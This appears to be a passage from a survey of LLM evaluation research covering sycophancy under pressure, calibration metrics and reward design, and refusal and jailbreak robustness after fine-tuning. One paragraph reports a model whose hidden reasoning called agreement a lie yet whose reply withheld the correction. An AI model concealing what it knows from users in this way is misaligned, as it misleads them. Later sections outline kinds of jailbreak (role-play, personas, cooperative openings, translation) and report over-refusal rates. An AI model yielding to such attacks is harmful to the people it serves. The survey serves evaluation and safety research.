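A changed answer is weaker evidence of sycophancy when the model was already close to evenly split. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reserves "pure sycophancy" for cases in which the model showed no uncertainty beforehand, and treats the rest as conformity driven by uncertainty. Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions near the point where a model's verdict switches. Uncertainty accounts for much of the yielding, but not all of it. In the three models that opinions moved most, about half of the total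 effect came from questions on which the model had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21.

A model may also change its answer because it didn't know the right one. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, recorded whether each model was right before the user objected. On TruthfulQA questions in six languages, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 65% of trials and Qwen 2.5 7B in 50%. Each model abandoned a correct answer in about 23% of all trials, so the 15-point difference came almost entirely from questions that Llama had initially got wrong. But Llama had fewer correct answers to begin with, so it gave up a larger share of them, 49% against Qwen's 35%. A report therefore needs to state whether its rate is a share of all trials or only of those where the model was initially right.

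An objection can also lead a model to find its own mistake. Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to distinguish this from capitulation. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15% of its second replies. Under most of the polite challenges, this rose to 70–91%, and the great majority of those recalculations ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without visible work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A plain flip rate would have counted Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's capitulations in the same way.

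How much room the model has to reply seems to matter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models couldn't finish reasoning, suppressing capitulation also suppressed self-correction. With full-length replies, the two were no longer linked, and self-correction was the larger effect. By contrast, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges in its conversational questions led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Both results support reporting corrections beside capitulations, particularly after training meant to reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that such training often made models worse at accepting genuine evidence, even when it also targeted that ability.

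### Too agreeable or too cold

A model can overcorrect for sycophancy by becoming cold as well as by becoming stubborn. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measures coldness separately from sycophancy. In one example, a manager is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. A sycophantic reply agrees about the motive without evidence. A cold reply points out the lack of evidence but ignores the frustration. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that the motive is unproven.

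FIGS contains 390 scenarios that test for sycophancy and 110 that test for calibrated validation, which means acknowledging what a user has shared without exaggerating or dismissing it. A language model plays the user for five messages, and a judge model scores the whole conversation. The researchers tested eight models current in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. Seven of the eight failed at most 5.5% of the validation scenarios. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic but failed 26% of the validation scenarios.

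A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, by between 24 and 57 percentage points. Validation failures also rose in all eight, a change that measuring sycophancy alone would have missed. The rise was statistically significant in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest drop in sycophancy, from 64% to 7%, but its validation failures rose from 5.5% to 42%. About half of the validation failures under the accuracy prompt were severe.

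The trade-off depends on the prompt. A different prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models that received it, with no more than two validation failures in 110. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so the result shows what is possible on this benchmark, and the prompt may not work as well elsewhere. We can also learn little about stubbornness from FIGS, because no model broke the FIGS rule about updating on evidence. The experiment changed prompts rather than weights, so it only suggests what fine-tuning against sycophancy might do.

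### Pressure over many turns

In FIGS, 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed most of them. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. A language model played a confidently mistaken user who answered each reply with a new argument. The user's opening question rested on a false factual premise in 100 conversations and on a stereotype in another 100. A conversation counted as collapsed only if the model asserted the false premise or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by turn 5 and by turn 25.

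| Model | False premise, turn 5 | False premise, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

In 2% to 8% of the conversations behind the false-premise figures, the model never stated the correct position, but that is too few to explain the pattern. GPT-5.6 Terra would have scored perfectly on stereotypes in a five-turn test, yet it gave in to the user in a fifth of the longer conversations. Few real users argue for 25 turns, so these rates measure endurance under sustained pressure more than everyday behaviour.

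The simulated user's persistence mattered, but so did adapting to the model's replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of false-premise conversations with the adaptive user, compared with 20% when the user followed a fixed script. The model's position weakened after emotional appeals 44% of the time, compared with 26% for all tactics together. However, the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so emotional appeals may have come when the model's position was already weakening. The experiment also had no equally long conversations without pressure, so it is unclear how much of the collapse was general instability.

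Four of the models exposed their written reasoning, and Tang and colleagues examined it at the moment of collapse. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and scenario. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply to the user omitted the note.

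## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

People use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. Perfect calibration means that the probability of being right, given a confidence of q, is q:

P(right | confidence = q) = q

A test rarely has enough answers at each exact confidence level to check calibration directly, so researchers use summary measures. The three most common measures can give conflicting results for the same set of answers.

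### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

For N answers, let qᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let cᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|, where each b is a "bin" of answers with similar confidence and n(b) is the number of answers in it
- Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) = the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half

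Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. For AUROC, 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Here are twenty invented answers, with one bin for each confidence level:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 70% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
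| 50% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 60% | | 0.200 |

The ECE is 0.20. The squared errors add up to 4.6, so the Brier score is 4.6 / 20 = 0.23. There are 12 × 8 = 96 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 51 pairs and ties in 29. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (51 + 14.5) / 96 = 0.68.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the 90% and 70% answers share a bin, their opposite errors partly cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.15 although no answer has changed. Most of the studies below use ten equal-width bins.

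ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model put 60% on all twenty answers, its ECE would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and a user couldn't tell which answers to check. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found this problem in one of their models, which was 85% to 100% confident about everything. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it got 91% right, so its ECE was only 0.09, but its AUROC was 0.50. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it got 12% right and its ECE was 0.88.

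AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.68. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but it also depends on accuracy. In the example it equals 0.24 + 0.045 − 0.055, where 0.24 is the score for giving every answer 60% confidence, 0.045 is the penalty for miscalibration and 0.055 is the credit for separating right answers from wrong ones.

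Accuracy also affects ECE. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so if it becomes more accurate, its ECE falls even though it is still 100% confident in every answer.

### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. They can use token probabilities, such as the probability of the chosen option letter relative to the other letters. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly high". Or they can ask the same question repeatedly and measure agreement, so that eight matching answers out of ten count as 80% confidence. This last method takes the most compute because the model has to answer every question many times.

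Fine-tuning can change a model's token probabilities, answer quality or stated confidence without changing the others. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the token probabilities of the example answers, and the increase can spread to other answers that are no better than before. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked Llama 3.1 8B through successive passes over a reading-comprehension dataset. From one pass to the next, average token probability rose for 53% of test answers, but only 8% of answers had both a higher probability and better quality. The confidence a model states in its text, such as "90%", depends on how the training examples express confidence, and ordinary training does nothing to make it match the token probabilities.

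The measures differ more when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once the reasoning reaches an answer, the tokens that repeat it have probabilities close to 1, even if another attempt would have reached a different answer. In one of Damani and colleagues' reasoning models, token probabilities and stated confidence had almost the same ECE on the same answers (0.36 and 0.37). The token probabilities were far too high overall, but they still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.72), while stated confidence did no better than chance (0.50).

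### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model to follow requests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compares three base models with their released instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the MMLU results in percent, from base to tuned.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
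| Mistral-7B | 59.6 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |

Qwen and Mistral are among the clearest cases of calibration drifting while accuracy held steady. Their accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points, but their token-probability ECE rose by 17 and 21 points. Across all three models and three benchmarks, token-probability ECE got worse in all nine comparisons, while stated-confidence ECE improved in six. For example, on ARC-Easy, a school science test, Llama was right 82.2% of the time both before and after tuning. Its average stated confidence rose from 49.2%, which was much too low, to 90.4%, which was a little too high, so its stated-confidence ECE fell from 33.0 to 8.5.

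In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Instruction tuning raised token-probability ECE by 13.1 points on average, and adding the chat template (the formatting that marks who is speaking) raised it by another 2.7. Stated confidence also became less well calibrated, with ECE rising in all six pairs.

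The studies used mostly different models and also asked about confidence in different ways. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which was usually right, so high confidence was often justified. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn. Three of those are always wrong, so a model that is 90% confident in whatever it sees will be poorly calibrated. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the only combination they shared, and both found that its stated confidence became less well calibrated.

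The second study also showed models the same answer both as their own reply and as part of the user's message. Their confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating therefore improved calibration without retraining.

Tuning does not always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models sort user requests into categories, using an approximate measure of confidence. After tuning, ECE rose in five of eight model pairs and fell in three, dropping by roughly half in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B.

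The effect of fine-tuning for a single task is even less predictable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and school maths, and tested how well twelve confidence scores ranked the answers by quality. The ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. This even split is probably misleading, because some scores are high when a model is sure and others are high when it is unsure. In the results, the two kinds mostly move by nearly equal and opposite amounts, as they would if nobody had reversed the second kind. Average token probability, which doesn't have this problem, became a better guide to quality in 13 of the 18 pairings of model and task. Four of the five declines were on school maths.

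### Preference training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute miscalibration after RLHF and DPO to "preference collapse". If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that reflected their preferences would favour A by 60 to 40, but preference training tends to push the model towards choosing A every time. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model gives one letter nearly all the probability whether or not it is right. The growth in firmness that Yao and colleagues measured after post-training fits this account, although some of it had other causes, since SFT also sharpens probabilities.

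The four preference-trained models in the study had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 on a mix of general, medical and science questions. Xiao and colleagues chose them partly because they were badly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B after finding its calibration decent. Their sample therefore doesn't support their description of the problem as universal.

Further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers cut ECE to between 0.02 and 0.07 and raised accuracy by one to four points. Win rates on preference tests stayed about the same. Temperature scaling, which takes much less compute, divides the model's raw scores by a single number so that its probabilities are less extreme. It lowered the ECE of the DPO-trained Llama model Tülu from 0.195 to 0.113, and accuracy stayed the same because the method doesn't change any answers. On a science test outside the training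 data, temperature scaling matched or beat the extra fine-tuning for two of the four models and did much worse for the other two.

Xiao and colleagues also examine when a model must lose accuracy to become calibrated. They define a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold, in the "calibratable regime", can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while one above it, in the "non-calibratable regime", must keep some calibration error. When they trained the models harder, in-domain accuracy for three of them rose from about 63% to between 83% and 85%, but ECE settled around 0.09 to 0.10. The researchers place these three models above the threshold.

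This seems to describe a problem in their training rather than a limit on all models. If a model always gave its top answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy, its ECE for those answers would be zero, however accurate it was. ECE is also a poor training target by itself. When the researchers trained on their calibration term alone, the model drifted towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

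### Why rewarding right answers encourages confident guessing

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess gets 0.1 on average and "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets 0 even if the model says "I'm 99% sure", the same as if it had expressed doubt.

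Training for accuracy affects agreement across samples more directly. Suppose that on some type of question the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that A is right in 60% of cases and B in the other 40%. The share of samples giving each answer then matches that answer's chance of being right. But the model's expected accuracy is only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and it could reach 60% by always answering A. Training for accuracy therefore pushes it towards complete agreement on an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a reward for correctness provides no incentive to keep any probability on alternatives.

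### Adding a Brier term

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and only −0.01 at 10%.

Their theorem has two parts. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance p that the answer is right. And among answers with honest confidence, the reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. Both follow from the expected reward:

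p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected score with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The expected score is therefore highest when q = p. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be correct has a higher maximum expected score.

The second part would fail with some other penalties. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest confidence gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score is also proper, but with it the expected reward for honest confidence is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and negative from there up to about p = 0.65. At a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets zero. A larger reward for correctness narrows this range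 but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. With a bounded penalty, a large enough reward for correctness always works, and for the Brier score a reward of 1 is enough.

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task where the model predicted the next draw from five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its ECE was 0.00 and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier score got 34% right, with an ECE of 0.02. On realistic questions, the logarithmic model didn't fail this way, though it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier model.

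### The comparison with the starting model

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 training examples, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. They measured the model's stated confidence.

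| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-trained and Brier-trained models are within a point of each other in accuracy on HotpotQA, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 0.37 and 0.03. The slightly more accurate model is therefore much worse calibrated. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

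Damani and colleagues also conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the result depends on the metric. On HotpotQA, the correctness reward lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, while AUROC dropped to chance. The model had become almost uniformly certain, so its ECE equalled its error rate (1 − 0.63 = 0.37), which had fallen. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths. Accuracy rose and ECE fell, but AUROC also fell, from 0.80 to 0.75 for token probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53 for stated confidence. They also report a rise in a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins. By their own formula, this version can't exceed ordinary ECE, yet some of the published values do, so the AUROC results are more reliable evidence.

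On the six other datasets, accuracy was nearly the same before and after training (53.3% and 53.9%), while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Calibration therefore got worse without a change in accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers asked the starting model to give its confidence as part of its answer, but they asked the trained model for a number in a sentence added after it had finished. When they gave the trained model the prompt that asks for an uncertainty analysis, its ECE on these datasets was 0.39, about the same as the starting model's. They also repeated the experiment with two other starting models. ECE outside the training domain stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2 and went from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B.

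The benefit of the Brier term is much better supported. It reduced ECE outside the training domain to between 0.17 and 0.21 for all three starting models. On CommonsenseQA, however, the Brier-trained model had a worse ECE than the overconfident one (0.30 against 0.09), because its confidence was too low on questions it mostly got right. Its AUROC was still far better (0.73 against 0.50).

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

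Damani and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy from the Brier term. Ma and colleagues disagree. Their explanation is that an overconfident model can reduce its calibration error by making its most confident responses less likely, but those responses are also more likely to be right, so accuracy suffers. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best possible outcome when the model can set its confidence freely for each answer, while Ma and colleagues describe what can go wrong before training reaches that outcome.

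Their remedy, DCPO, gives separate rewards to the part of the output that solves the problem and the part that states the confidence. On five maths tests, it averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the baseline. A model trained only for correctness averaged 60.4% in the runs that took confidence from token probabilities and 57.4% in those that used stated confidence. RLCR also states its confidence, so the 57.4% baseline is the closer comparison, and RLCR's accuracy is about one percentage point below it.

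*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds a second stated confidence, r, for the reasoning that led to the answer. If the answer is right, the model receives a penalty proportional to (q − r)², which discourages high confidence in an answer reached by doubtful reasoning. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is proportional to r². The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on maths problems.

| Model | Maths accuracy | ECE | Other tests, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
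|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2% | 0.54 | 43.5% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the two points of maths accuracy that RLCR lost, and had a lower ECE. But on the other tests, its AUROC was only just above chance, so although its confidence there was closer to the right level overall, it didn't help much in deciding which answers to trust. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, AUROC on those tests was 0.69.

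The extra penalties also remove the exact guarantee that honest confidence earns the highest expected reward. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would maximise its expected reward by stating about 48%. Lowering stated confidence may well help models that start out overconfident, but a developer who uses such a reward should also check for underconfidence.

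Lee and Lee also report results for a correctness reward alone. In the experiment shown in the table, it barely changed ECE outside maths, which went from 0.49 to 0.50. In their other experiments, which used Qwen3-8B, a Llama model, and HotpotQA as the training data, ECE rose by 0.09 to 0.14. Accuracy also fell by four to six points in each of those, so a developer who tested accuracy on the same datasets would have had some warning.

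## Refusal and jailbreak robustness

Calibration tests use questions that a model should try to answer. Safety tests also need requests that it should decline, and harmless ones that it might decline by mistake. Three rates cover these cases:

- direct refusal rate = share of plainly worded harmful requests that the model declines
- attack success rate (ASR) = share of jailbreak attempts that yield harmful help
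- over-refusal rate = share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model declines

A model over-refuses, for example, if it won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The three rates can rank models differently, as in this invented example:

| Model | Direct refusal (higher is better) | ASR (lower is better) | Over-refusal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | 4% |
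| B | 95% | 15% | 20% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Model A does better than Model B on plain harmful requests and on harmless ones, but Model B resists jailbreaks better. The model that refuses everything has perfect scores for direct refusal and attack success rate (ASR), because both rates use only harmful requests. Only the over-refusal rate, which uses harmless requests, shows that this model is useless.

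Published papers use these terms inconsistently. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses "harmfulness rate" for the share of plain harmful requests that get harmful replies, and "ASR" (attack success rate) only for attacks. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "ASR" for plain requests too. Keeping the two terms separate is clearer, because a model's harmfulness rate can stay low while its ASR rises. The harmfulness rate also isn't simply 100% minus the direct refusal rate, since a reply can instead be evasive, off-topic or incoherent.

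### Kinds of attack

The simplest jailbreaks reframe a request, for instance as fiction, role-play or a translation exercise. Others try to get the model to start its reply cooperatively, in the hope that it will continue that way. Automated attacks use a program to search for wording that makes a harmful reply more likely, and multi-turn attacks spread the persuasion over a conversation. A low attack success rate (ASR) for one kind of attack is weak evidence of robustness to the others.

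ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A published ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries per request.

### What harmless training data does to refusal

Much of the later work on this problem builds on Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 plain harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

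| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

These rises came from ordinary data and, for Llama, Meta's recommended settings. Explicitly harmful training data did far more damage. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the problem worse. Adding refusals to the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 of them and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the starting rate. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the categories most consistently affected.

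More recent work has tested fine-tuning on the kind of data a business might use. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. Averaged across the models, strong refusals on the SORRY-Bench refusal benchmark fell from 42.6% to single digits, and harmful compliance rose.

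The starting figure of 42.6% looks low partly because SORRY-Bench includes some requests that many chatbots will answer. According to Fraser and colleagues, its 44 risk categories include terrorism and financial crime but also political persuasion and unqualified legal or medical advice. A fall of more than 30 points is still large.

Choudhari and Singh compared three versions of the booking data: one without personal information, one with it, and one with it but with the speakers' roles swapped. Refusal weakened most when the data contained personal information. In those runs, the share of replies that were both harmful and leaked personal information reached double-digit percentages. The models sometimes leaked identifying details even when answering philosophical questions. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but didn't reliably restore refusal, so removing personal data seems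 worthwhile for safety as well as privacy.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Accidental Vulnerability*, a 2026 conference paper on which dataset features make a model easier to jailbreak. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful, and ran three automated attacks on each fine-tuned model.

| Training data | Average ASR | MMLU | GSM8K |
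|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.8% | 68.0% | 75.7% |
| Alpaca | 20.4% | 67.9% | 75.9% |
| Engineering | 20.0% | 68.1% | 76.0% |
| Legal | 21.7% | 68.1% | 76.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Harmful, first set | 42.5% | 67.1% | 75.5% |
| Harmful, second set | 61.7% | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The harmful sets give a clear example of safety collapsing while accuracy barely changes, but the evidence from the harmless sets is thin. The published rates are all multiples of 1.25 points, which is consistent with 80 prompts per attack. If so, the legal and cybersecurity models were each jailbroken in seven more of 240 attempts than the starting model, and the engineering model in three more. These differences could easily be due to chance.

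The link between ASR and dataset features is also weaker than it looks. ASR was higher for datasets with longer answers (correlation 0.71) and more toxic language in the prompts (0.71), and lower for those with more varied vocabulary in the answers (−0.71). The published p-values are consistent with treating the data as 18 points, from six datasets and three attacks. But each feature has only one value per dataset, so there are only six independent points, too few for a correlation of 0.71 to be statistically significant. Two of the six datasets were harmful and had by far the highest ASRs. The correlations may therefore mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless data, which doesn't help a developer choose between two harmless datasets.

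The fine-tuning method may partly explain why some effects are large and others small. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca examples, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, and tested it on the same harmful requests as the 2023 study.

| Fine-tuning | Harmfulness rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
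| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, but full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered MMLU accuracy by nearly 14 points, and on 5,000 examples it left the model close to guessing. Anyone who ran MMLU would have noticed these drops. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying because accuracy fell by only three points while the harmfulness rate rose sevenfold. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, LoRA on the same amount of data raised the rate only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

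### Six training objectives compared

If the training method matters, a developer might hope to choose a safer one. *Objective Matters*, by Vennemeyer and colleagues (January 2026), compares six training objectives. Two are SFT and DPO. The others are:

- KL-regularised tuning, which is SFT with a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which combines SFT on the preferred answer with a term that favours it over a rejected one
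- conditional fine-tuning, which adds a control marker to the prompt in training and again in use
- inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request and doesn't adopt it generally

The researchers fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, using LoRA and budgets of 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The training data covered school maths (GSM8K), engineering, law and cybersecurity. They measured attack success rate (ASR) with five fixed ways of rewriting a harmful request: a cooperative opening, an unrestricted persona, role-play, an encyclopedia format and translation.

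The paper's main claim is that the fine-tuning objectives are about equally safe at small budgets, but that at large budgets SFT and DPO make models much easier to jailbreak, while ORPO and KL regularisation limit this effect. The paper's averages for Llama 3.1 8B over all attacks and budgets give this claim little support. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) in percent with 95% intervals.

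| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
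| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

On maths, SFT had the second-lowest ASR and KL-regularised tuning the highest, with no overlap between their intervals, which is the reverse of the headline result. The table allows 60 comparisons between two objectives on the same data, and the intervals are separate in only four, all on maths. ORPO has the lower ASR in three of these, and SFT has a lower ASR than KL-regularised tuning in the fourth.

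An average over budgets can hide differences that appear only at large budgets. With the unrestricted-persona attack, ASR rose most steeply under SFT and DPO as the maths budget grew, and it ended lowest under ORPO. But if the headline pattern held for every attack, with the objectives equal at small budgets and KL regularisation safer at large ones, KL regularisation would have a lower average ASR than SFT. Its average is three points higher, so the pattern must fail for some of the attacks or budgets.

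ORPO's lower ASR may come from extra safety training and not from the form of its objective. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed across objectives, but ORPO and DPO also used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with the unsafe one marked as rejected, while SFT used no unsafe answers. The pairs alone can't explain the result, though, since DPO used them too and did no better than SFT.

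ORPO also learned less maths. At 800,000 tokens it had an ASR of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%, while inoculation prompting had 9.3% and 73.5%. For most developers, lowering ASR by 0.6 points isn't worth losing 13.5 points of accuracy. The KL regularisation penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so a stronger one might do better. The experiment gives developers little reason to prefer any of the six on safety grounds.

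### Why refusal weakens

Researchers have three main explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal. They are compatible, since one is about which part of a reply safety training changes, another is about what the fine-tuning examples teach, and the third is about which weights safety training and fine-tuning share.

**Shallow safety training.** Even a base model with no safety training tends to continue a reply that begins "I cannot" as a refusal. Safety training can therefore produce good test results by changing little more than the opening words of replies, and later training that changes those words can undo the safety training.

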